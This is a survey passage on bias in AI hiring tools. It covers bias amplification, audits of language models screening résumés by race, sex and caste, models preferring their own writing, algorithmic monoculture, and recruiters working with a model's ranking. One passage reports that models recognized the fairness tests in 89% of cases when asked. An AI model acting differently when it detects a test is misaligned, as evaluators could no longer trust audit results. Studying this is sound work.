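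An employer can make the same mistake by comparing this year's selections with records from earlier years. The earlier recruiters who ignored sex interviewed 60% of applicants with a certificate and 30% of those without. Suppose that in the training years 60% of the men and 50% of the women had the certificate, so 48% of the men and 45% of the women got interviews. This year 80% of the men and 40% of the women have it. A model that selects applicants with and without the certificate at exactly the old rates will pick 54% of the men and 42% of the women. The gap grows from 3 points to 12 because the applicants have changed, without any amplification by the model. The employer can avoid this mistake by setting aside some of the earlier applicants' records before training, then comparing the model's decisions about those applicants with the recruiters' decisions.

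The choice of baseline can change the sign of the measured amplification. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on pronouns in sentences about occupations. The same pronoun choices gave an amplification of 0.14 when compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", and −0.13 when compared with US employment statistics.

Two models with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can also amplify a gap by different amounts because their training started from different random numbers. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend training a model several times and reporting the range of results. They surveyed 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave no margin of error.

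### When a gap stays the same or shrinks

A model that outputs estimated chances tends to reproduce a gap if it can identify the groups well, as the model for the 400 applicants did. If the employer uses the scores without applying a cutoff, the model has not enlarged the gap. Very accurate yes-or-no predictions also leave a gap nearly unchanged, as the last row of the first table shows.

The gap in scores shrinks when group membership is hard to infer from the model's inputs, as in the faint-picture test by Hall and colleagues and in the blinded model, where career breaks were the only clue to group membership.

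Training one model for everyone can also reduce a disparity. Subramonian and colleagues colored handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabeled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits would do much worse than one trained only on red. A network trained on both did about equally well on each color, because what it learned from the cleaner red examples also applied to the green ones. By analogy, if an employer's records of women's performance are less reliable than those of men's, but the same qualities make both succeed, a shared model could narrow the difference in errors.

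Much of the experimental evidence on amplification concerns images, not résumés. The nearest evidence from text is *Bias in Bios*, where women made up a smaller share of the surgeons a model classified correctly than of the surgeons in the data. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a program that matches résumés to jobs, trained on data in which 72% of the résumés came from men. Adding applicants' gender to the training data widened the gap in its rankings by about 10%, or by about 6% with the paper's improved training method. But this compares two versions of the program, not the program with the employers' past decisions, so it doesn't show whether either version amplified the original gap. A model can also have the opposite effect in practice, as in Cowgill's experiment with software engineers, where it increased the hiring of women.

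Even a model with no amplification can be unfair, as the program at St George's was. Wang and Russakovsky make the same point with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They compared two racial groups and found almost no amplification at nearly every cutoff. Yet at every realistic cutoff, the tool wrongly rated people in one group as high-risk much more often than people in the other.

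## Using a general language model to rate résumés

Amazon trained its rater on ten years of résumés from its own applicants. An employer today can skip that step and use a large language model, a general model that a developer has trained on vast amounts of text and then adjusted with further training. The employer sends the model a prompt, usually a job advertisement, a résumé and a question such as whether to interview the applicant.

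Developers first train a general language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. If the text connects engineering with men more often than with women, the model's predictions will too. The developers then train the model on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids answers the developers consider harmful.

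Neither stage uses the employer's records. The rater can therefore be prejudiced even if the company's recruiters have always treated men and women alike, or fair even if they haven't. The employer can choose the model, the prompt and what to do with the answer, but it can't choose a better label or remove a proxy from the training data. If it trains the model further on its own past decisions, the model can also learn any prejudice in them.

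To answer yes or no, the model computes a probability for each word that could come next. Researchers often have it output the most likely word every time to make the results easier to repeat. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.52 when a résumé has a white-sounding name and 0.49 when it has a Black-sounding one. The model then answers yes for the first name and no for the second. If the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.89, it answers yes both times, although the name changed the probability by the same amount. A yes-or-no test therefore detects a small preference only among borderline applicants.

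### Yes-or-no decisions across model generations

Gao and colleagues ran such a test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 advertisements for entry-level US jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether the applicant should get a phone interview. In a separate test of 13 of the models, they compared 48,048 pairs of male and female applicants.

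The table gives the gaps for eight models in percentage points. A positive number means the model's answer was yes more often for white-sounding names or for men. An asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
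| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white-sounding names and men. None of the 13 later models clearly favored white-sounding names, and nine favored Black-sounding names, although two of those nine results are weak. Of the 12 later models tested for sex bias, ten favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap.

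Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the race gap from field experiments, but the match is only partial. The model's gap is almost the same in percentage points as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues measured among large employers, but it is smaller in relative terms. The model gave a positive answer for 91% of applicants, while the employers contacted about a quarter. White-sounding names therefore got about 2% more positive answers than Black-sounding ones from the model, compared with 9% more from the employers. The employers also showed almost no average difference between men and women, whereas the model favored men.

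The overall approval rate also affects how serious the largest gap is. Claude 3 Haiku approved only 25% of applicants, so a gap of 5.80 points means it approved roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. The impact ratio is about 0.79, just below the warning level in US guidance.

The finding that the direction changed depends on a single model from 2023. The researchers also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some newer models can do before they answer, which an employer might leave on. GPT-oss-120b's answer was yes for 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the sex test, which looks odd, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

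### Where the change may have come from

Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stage of training first pushed the models past neutrality, then brought them back toward it as developers got better at this training. OpenAI's three models in the table fit that explanation, but GLM-5.1 doesn't, since it is the newest model tested and still favored Black-sounding names by 1.60 points.

The researchers also report that models with a larger race gap tend to have a larger sex gap in the same direction, which would suggest a common cause, but this pattern depends on including GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the published gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models tested for both, and about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

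In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format, added male or female first names, and had five models score them from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average than those with male names. The difference was clear in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not in Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the names nearly eliminated the difference.

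The models favored women as doctors and finance managers as well as nurses and secretaries, and the effect was smallest for nurses. Human recruiters tend to favor women mainly in female-dominated jobs, so the models' pattern differs from what we would expect if they had simply absorbed human habits.

This makes the later training a plausible cause but doesn't rule out changes in the text the models learned from. Neither team tested a model before and after its later training, which would be the direct way to find out.

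Earlier research on a different kind of program had similar results. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that these models favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and that Black men did worst. Keita and colleagues add that the models favored female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. In the other cases, the models may have favored male-associated names or shown no preference.

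An embedding model produces numbers, not written answers, so it may never have had the training that teaches a model how to answer people. If an employer used one to choose which résumés a chat model reads, testing only the chat model would miss any prejudice in that choice.

### The same model, a different question

In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues summarize their own experiment. They made about 361,000 résumés with randomly chosen work experience, education and skills, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

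These differences are small on a scale of 100, but they can affect who passes because many applicants score close to any cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of the résumés reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than white men, while white women were 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely to pass than white men. Comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants would have shown a score difference of only about 0.07 points, because the results for Black men and Black women nearly cancel out.

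GPT-3.5 Turbo thus favored women when it gave scores, although a model of the same name favored men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer. The conflict might arise because the name covers several versions, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier studies that got conflicting results from a single version. One found extensive race and sex bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

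The position of the cutoff could also matter, because a model's preferences among weak applicants may differ from its preferences among strong ones. A model that accepts 91% of applicants rejects only the weakest, while a cutoff of 80 selects roughly the strongest third.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, showed more directly that the bias depends on the question asked. They gave 120 résumés to seven older models and asked, in separate requests, how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them and how much to pay. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as better qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries.

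Keita and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in a much larger test. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. The average estimated salary was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between ethnic groups were much less consistent from model to model.

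The same models also suggested ten suitable jobs for each applicant. The lists for men and women had few exact titles in common, but this may not reflect bias, because in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two answers to an identical prompt differed about as much as the answers for a man and a woman. The clearer difference was in the top suggestion, which was a managerial job 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men.

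### Names, pronouns and gendered wording

The male and female versions that Keita and colleagues used differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. To separate the effects of wording and name on the salary estimates, they also made mixed versions of 300 résumés, with a man's name and the female wording or a woman's name and the male wording. Four models estimated salaries for them.

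The table shows how much each change raised the estimates when the models took the role of an ordinary recruiter. The figures are percentages of the average salary for the original female versions, and an asterisk again marks a result that could be due to chance.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
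| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

The name, title and pronouns account for 59% of the gap for DeepSeek, 36% for Llama and 32% for Mistral. In the senior expert role, these details had a detectable effect only for Llama, accounting for 54% of the gap. The male wording raised the estimates for every model in both roles. These shares are rough because they are based on only 300 résumés.

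GPT-4o-mini favored women in the yes-or-no test but gave the male versions higher salaries. These results don't conflict, because the yes-or-no test changed only the name, while the salary gap came from differences in wording. When Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns, the model's salary estimates showed no clear advantage for men.

It is debatable how much of the wording effect is prejudice. Some of the male phrases, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", suggest more responsibility, so a recruiter might reasonably expect someone who uses them to earn more. But the effect still matters if men use such phrases more often than equally experienced women do.

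The models also wrote a short recommendation for each version. They described the women in warmer terms and the men as more forceful, but mostly because they repeated adjectives already in the résumé. Someone who read only the recommendations might conclude that the models had added a stereotype.

### The advertisement and the instructions

Kitahara and Yamaguchi changed the job advertisement rather than the applicant, as most of these experiments did. They had six small models rate, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited a candidate described in the prompt as male or female. Half of the 40 invented advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

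Women's average score was 6.72 for the competitive advertisements and 7.53 for the collaborative ones. Men's scores were 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets also advertised different jobs, such as Regional Director in the competitive set and Patient Care Coordinator in the collaborative one. But women's scores still differed by 0.69 points when the researchers removed the job titles, so the text of the advertisement seems to matter.

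Kitahara and Yamaguchi interpret this as a penalty for women. However, they tested whether each sex's scores differed between the two kinds of advertisement, not whether women's scores differed from men's. On average, men scored 0.13 points higher than women for the competitive advertisements, while women scored 0.42 points higher for the collaborative ones. The wording may therefore change which sex scores higher, but these tests don't establish that.

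In a second set of advertisements, the researchers compared language about equal opportunity with language about tradition, polish and cultural fit. The average score for Black candidates fell from 8.45 with the first kind of language to 6.25 with the second, while the average for white candidates fell from 7.16 to 6.16. The second kind of language removed most of Black candidates' advantage over white candidates, who had the lowest average in both cases.

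Other parts of the prompt also affect the results. Keita and colleagues told the model to base its salary estimate on the name alone, even though it still received the whole résumé, and the salary gap grew in eight of the ten combinations they tested. Giving the model the role of a fairness-trained expert narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking a model to explain its decision made it 15% to 26% less likely to hire anyone. Keita and colleagues also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who added realistic context to the prompt and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female applicants.

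A test with a bare prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how a commercial product using the same model rates résumés. Testing also needs to include the employer's own job advertisement and instructions.

### Tests of newer models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. It used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and presented every profile under 40 different names. The models rated the applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked them in groups of four.

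None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or sex showed a clear gap once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In the hiring decisions, the models accepted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black-sounding and white-sounding names was 0.2 percentage points. Applicants with Black-sounding names received ratings about 0.05 points higher, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce. Being first in a list of four improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any the researchers measured for race or sex.

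A model might show no gap because the test is easy to recognize. When the four applicants had identical profiles apart from their names, the models always ranked them as equal. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models these requests in a new session and asked their purpose, and 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore also used groups of applicants whose qualifications differed, and balanced the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. Only 2% of the answers then described a bias test, and the rankings still showed no detectable gap.

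This makes the result more convincing, but names were the only sign of race or sex, and there may still be an effect too small for the test to detect. Four of the five models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, although turning it on for two models brought the difference in ratings closer to zero.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested the effect of caste by putting Indian surnames on résumés and having four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score them. It found no significant difference in scores between surnames from Scheduled Castes and Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, and other surnames.

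Some individual scores nevertheless differed greatly. After the researchers removed qualifications from a surgeon's résumé, the DeepSeek model scored it 30 under the name Rahul Damor (Damor is a protected group's surname) and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and a large set of scores will always contain some extreme pairs. Still, equally qualified people's scores can differ arbitrarily even when the average gap is zero, and a cutoff of 50 would have rejected Damor and passed Tiwari.

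The simple account that a model repeats the prejudice in its data therefore describes general language models poorly. It fits the race result for GPT-3.5-turbo fairly well. But if the general text used to train the newer models contained the same prejudice, their later training seems to have removed it from the decisions that Vohra and Ravikiran tested. In several of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, that training may even have reversed the preference, which is no fairer to an applicant who loses an interview for having a man's name.

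The salary results also show that a model may favor women in one output and men in another. Vohra and Ravikiran did not ask for salaries, so their results don't show whether newer models still estimate lower salaries for women. An employer who checked only a model's interview decisions and then used it to suggest starting pay would be relying on an untested output.

### Preference for a model's own writing

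Language models can also favor a résumé for its style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write a new opening summary for each of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

Most of the models strongly preferred their own summaries. The researchers report a bias of 67% to 82%, which is easy to mistake for the share of choices that the model's own summary won. It is actually the difference between two selection rates. If a model picks its own summary in a share p of cases, it picks the other in 1 − p, and the difference is

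p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A bias of 67% means the model picked its own summary about 84 times in 100, and a bias of 82% means it did so 91 times.

To check whether the models preferred their own summaries simply because those were better, Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, and had 18 people judge which summaries were better. Most models still strongly preferred their own. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

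The preference was much less consistent when the competing summary came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over those by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, but those two models did not consistently favor their own. Some of the bias against human writing may therefore be a preference for machine-written prose in general.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with cover letters. Eleven models wrote letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of the models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the scoring models were given only the letter, letters from the most favored model gained 0.45 points on average and those from the least favored lost 0.53. When they were also given the candidate's CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. The earlier experiment also used summaries without the rest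 of the résumé, so its results probably overstate the effect on a complete application.

Self-preference also differed by model. When the CV was included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own almost nothing extra. These amounts are small compared with the average 2.25-point gap between strong and moderate candidates, but they can matter when candidates are close. In the worst combination of models, about two in every 25 strong candidates fell behind weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter.

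The papers differ on the cause of the bias. Xu and colleagues attribute it to a model's ability to recognize its own writing. Pagan and colleagues explain most of it by ordinary features, such as how readable a letter is and how closely it follows the job advertisement, and find little sign of a further "fingerprint". If Pagan and colleagues are right, applicants could gain much of the advantage by imitating the style, whichever tool they used.

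This could produce a disparity if different groups of people use different tools, even though none of it is prejudice against a group. The least successful letters came from two small models that run free of charge on an ordinary laptop, which Pagan and colleagues included to represent applicants without a paid subscription. If 60% of men and 40% of women used a writing tool that added 0.2 points, men's average score would be 0.04 points higher, about a quarter of the advantage that female names had in the Japanese experiment. Neither experiment addressed whether men and women, or richer and poorer applicants, differ this much in the tools they use.

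## One model across many employers and recruiters

An applicant whom one recruiter unfairly rejects can apply elsewhere, and the next recruiter may overlook different people. But if the next employer uses the same model, the same résumé gets the same score. A market in which many employers rely on the same or similar models is called an algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

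### Ten applications

Suppose a woman applies for ten similar jobs, and each employer rejects half its applicants at the first stage. If ten recruiters judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten employers use one model with the same cutoff, she gets the same decision from each, and the chance is 50%. Applicants pass five times on average in both cases. With independent recruiters, 98% of them pass between two and eight times, while with the shared model half pass all ten times and the rest never pass.

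Prejudices can also cancel out if they differ. Suppose five of the recruiters reject 60% of women and 40% of men, and the other five do the reverse. Men and women then both pass five times on average. If all ten employers adopt a model that reproduces the first five recruiters' decisions, women pass four times on average and men six. The experiment by Kline and colleagues showed that real employers differ in this way.

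If all ten recruiters share a prejudice, judging separately doesn't remove it. Women pass four times out of ten on average, with or without the shared model. But independent recruiters would all reject the same woman only 0.6% of the time, compared with 60% when they all use the model.

Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that in May 2023 HireVue was supplying algorithms to more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and to eight of the ten biggest federal agencies. A vendor may train a separate model for each client, so employers with the same vendor don't always use the same model. But separate models can still make similar mistakes if they share training data or an underlying model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) therefore extends the idea of monoculture from identical systems to similar ones. That definition includes employers who send résumés to the same large language model with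 different prompts.

### What one vendor's records show

The best evidence comes from the records of pymetrics, whose models rate people on games rather than résumés. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants when all the applications were pooled. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, above the US warning level of 0.8. But pooling can hide gaps. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals for men and women could still look equal.

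The researchers therefore tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance, after correcting for the number of tests. They found it against Black applicants at 10.6% of positions, or 82 of the 772 with enough data. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared at 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. Adverse impact against white applicants appeared at 0.5% of positions. Sex made much less difference. Adverse impact against women appeared at 1.75% of positions, and against men at 0.1%.

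If the models had recommended every group at those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. These gaps existed despite the company's efforts to remove bias.

The figures measure disparity, not prejudice, because the researchers had no independent measure of how well anyone would do the job. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think this makes their count too low, partly because it left many positions with too little data to test.

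### Rejected everywhere

The records also show how often the models turned down the same person for every position. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The 10% figure is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce. If half the applicants for every position were rejected independently, about 6% of people would be rejected all four times and 0.1% all ten times. At the models' average rejection rate of 41.8%, these figures would be even lower.

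Shared models explain little of this. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. The more common cause was probably similar models using the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for any application in the next 330 days. Résumé ratings might repeat less often, since people can rewrite a résumé for each job.

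Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment by Kline and colleagues, treating invented applicants with the same name and personal traits as one person. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce, but those applicants did not do better overall. Employers contacted only about a quarter of them, so independent decisions would leave 6.4% of people with no reply after ten applications. Of the 124 invented people, 3.2% got no reply. The pymetrics applicants therefore stand out because their rejections were correlated, not because an unusually large share were rejected everywhere.

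The comparison is also weak because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ. A weak applicant may be rejected everywhere even if every recruiter judges independently. Suppose half of all applicants face a 22% chance of rejection at each job and the other half a 78% chance. Ten independent recruiters would then all reject about 4% of applicants, the same share as the pymetrics models. Real differences would have to be large to explain the whole result, but they could explain part of it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes without a measure of applicants' quality.

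They also simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. They had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them. Every one of these applicants was recommended by at least 52 of the models.

However, nobody applies for every job, so the researchers next limited each person to models for jobs that other people had applied for alongside that person's actual choices. People then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In reality, 84% of applicants applied for only one position that used pymetrics. A recommendation only put an applicant in the pool that a recruiter might consider, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

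### How a more accurate model can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can lose from monoculture too, even if the shared model is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. In the paper's basic setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can make its own ranking or use a model's ranking, which is identical for both. A randomly chosen firm goes first and hires the top person on its list, then the other hires the highest-ranked person on its own list who is still available.

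A small example uses the Mallows model, one of the paper's standard assumptions about errors. Under this assumption, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the shared hiring model's ranking does so 59.8% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

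| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 2.242 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the model | 2.277 | 2.236 |

A firm hires better people with the model, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and their hires average 2.236, less than the 2.242 they would average if neither firm used it. They do worse because both miss the best candidate whenever the shared ranking puts that person last, which happens 12.7% of the time. With separate rankings, the second firm makes its own judgment, and both miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time.

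Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists, for any level of accuracy in the firms' own rankings, if two conditions hold:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first person on either list is better on average than the second person on that list.
- A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down because each driver has a reason to use it.

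The theorem shows that a loss is possible but doesn't establish that it is large or common. In the example, the loss is only about 0.3% and occurs only when the model ranks the best candidate first between roughly 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the model is more accurate than that, both firms gain from sharing it. The paper gives one case with a loss of about 4%. It also describes a type of ranking error for which sharing has no effect, and another for which a firm choosing among 15 candidates can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

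In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) found that if each firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of rankings would give. This holds for any number of firms and rankings.

The proof starts with the people the firms would hire under the best choice. Some of them already have jobs with firms that chose earlier, so their value isn't lost. The others are still available when their firm's turn comes. That firm could hire someone at least as good, on average, by switching to the ranking it would use under the best choice. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms are already doing at least that well. One of these two groups accounts for at least half the total value, which gives the limit.

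This result is less reassuring about prejudice. It assumes, roughly, that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A prejudiced model might violate this assumption by usually ranking a strong woman below a slightly weaker man. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as violations get worse, and that the loss has no limit if violations can be arbitrarily bad.

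### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

Raghavan later co-wrote a defense of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that the usual objection confuses failing a screening with not getting a job. In the example with ten applications, far more people pass at least once if recruiters judge independently, but the employers have no more jobs to offer. If there are 100 applicants for 90 jobs and every job is filled, ten people are left out whether or not the employers share a model.

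Rejection by one employer also doesn't imply rejection by all when each hires the best person still available. If the first employer takes the top candidate, the next takes the runner-up. Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates and two firms. A shared model can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate is left out in two. Two separate models can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate is left out in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, the risk of being left out is one in three in both cases.

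By this argument, the pymetrics results do not show that monoculture increased unemployment, but the argument assumes that employers fill their jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when employers must simultaneously choose whom to interview. Suppose two employers can each interview one person. One applicant has a 90% chance of passing any interview, and another has a 60% chance. If both employers interview the first applicant, they make at most one hire between them, and 0.9 on average. If they interview different people, they make 1.5 hires on average.

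An employer who expects this competition has a reason to choose the second applicant, since a 60% chance of a hire is better than half of a 90% chance. In the theory, employers who anticipate one another spread out and come close to the best possible result when each can interview only a few people. In practice, they may not know which applicants other employers are pursuing. Baek and colleagues estimate that an employer could need hundreds of past cases to work this out from its own records, so they recommend that hiring platforms show how many others are interviewing each applicant. Hedden and Raghavan mention such crowding only as a small caveat.

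Monoculture can change which people are without jobs, even if the number stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan imagine an extreme case in which every available model ranks all the members of some group last, but different models do this to different groups. Sharing one model could then shut a whole group out of work, while a mixture would give people from every group a chance. If no model is that prejudiced, a shared model can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by bad luck. They conclude that neither system is clearly worse.

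These cases leave out the milder prejudice that is more typical of résumé raters. A model that takes a few points off every woman's score will exclude more women than it should, though not all of them. If the employers would otherwise have had different prejudices, those would have tended to cancel out, and sharing one model prevents that.

Another objection concerns whether applicants have any chance at all. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* argues that people have a weighty complaint if they have a claim to something but never had any chance of getting it. Its example is a patient with moderate kidney disease who would benefit from a transplant but has no chance of one, because the organ always goes to whoever has the strongest claim. An applicant might have a similar complaint if every employer used the same model and it always ranked them low.

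Hedden and Raghavan reply that some applicants are better qualified, so fairness may require employers to hire the best. They add that even if people should have chances in proportion to their merit, always hiring the stronger applicant can come closer to that ideal than a lottery. If two applicants deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer than tossing a coin. This reply depends on the model judging merit accurately. If a man and a woman deserve equal chances and the model always picks the man, a coin toss would give both the chances they deserve.

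Monoculture can make prejudice easier to find and correct, because examining one model is easier than tracing the combined effect of dozens. A single model can also combine several judgments. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which each firm's estimate of a candidate contained random error. Averaging all the firms' estimates into one shared score produced the best hires, followed closely by using separate estimates, with one ordinary shared estimate third. Averaging helped because the errors were independent, but it would not remove a prejudice common to all the estimates. Collecting so many separate estimates could also be expensive.

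The objection they take most seriously is that a shared system may stop learning about people too soon. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform happen to ignore a good applicant, the platform may stop showing that person to anyone. But separate systems would make different early mistakes. In a simulation of 1,000 successive choices between two options, people who shared all their information more often failed to identify the better option than people divided into separate groups did.

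### When recruiters work with a model's ranking

A recommendation affects an applicant only if somebody acts on it, so even a moderate amount of independent judgment makes a large difference. In the example with ten applications, suppose recruiters follow the shared model some of the time and otherwise decide independently, rejecting half of all applicants. If they always follow the model, 50% of applicants fail everywhere. This falls to 17% if they follow it 80% of the time, and to 2.8% if they follow it half the time.

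*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 23 candidates on average. Since 2023, a model has first given the recruiter a list of 100 recommended candidates to use or skip. The model learned from whether candidates had responded positively when recruiters contacted them about a job. The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months from April 2023.

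The researchers divided women's chance of being selected by men's, so a value of 1 means equal chances. To calculate this ratio for the model alone, they took as many names from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted.

| Candidates selected | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the model's list | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
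| – those they chose from the list | 0.791 |
| – those they found in later searches | 0.876 |

The model's lists were less balanced by sex than the recruiters' own choices, and combining the two gave the most balanced result. Among candidates on the model's list, selections became more balanced as recruiters looked more closely. The ratio was 0.650 for candidates whose summaries recruiters saw, 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 for those they contacted.

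The advantage of the combination is less certain than it looks in the table. Recruiters decided for each job whether to check the list, partly based on the job's apparent difficulty and industry. The model's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. So women may have had somewhat better chances in the first set of jobs whatever the recruiters did. That difference of about 0.03 could account for much of the 0.041 gap between checking the list and skipping it.

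The paper's text reports this gap as a statistically significant 0.063. But 0.063 is the difference between recruiters who skipped the list and the later searches alone, so the significance test may refer to that comparison. Kaya also works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two authors with access to the data.

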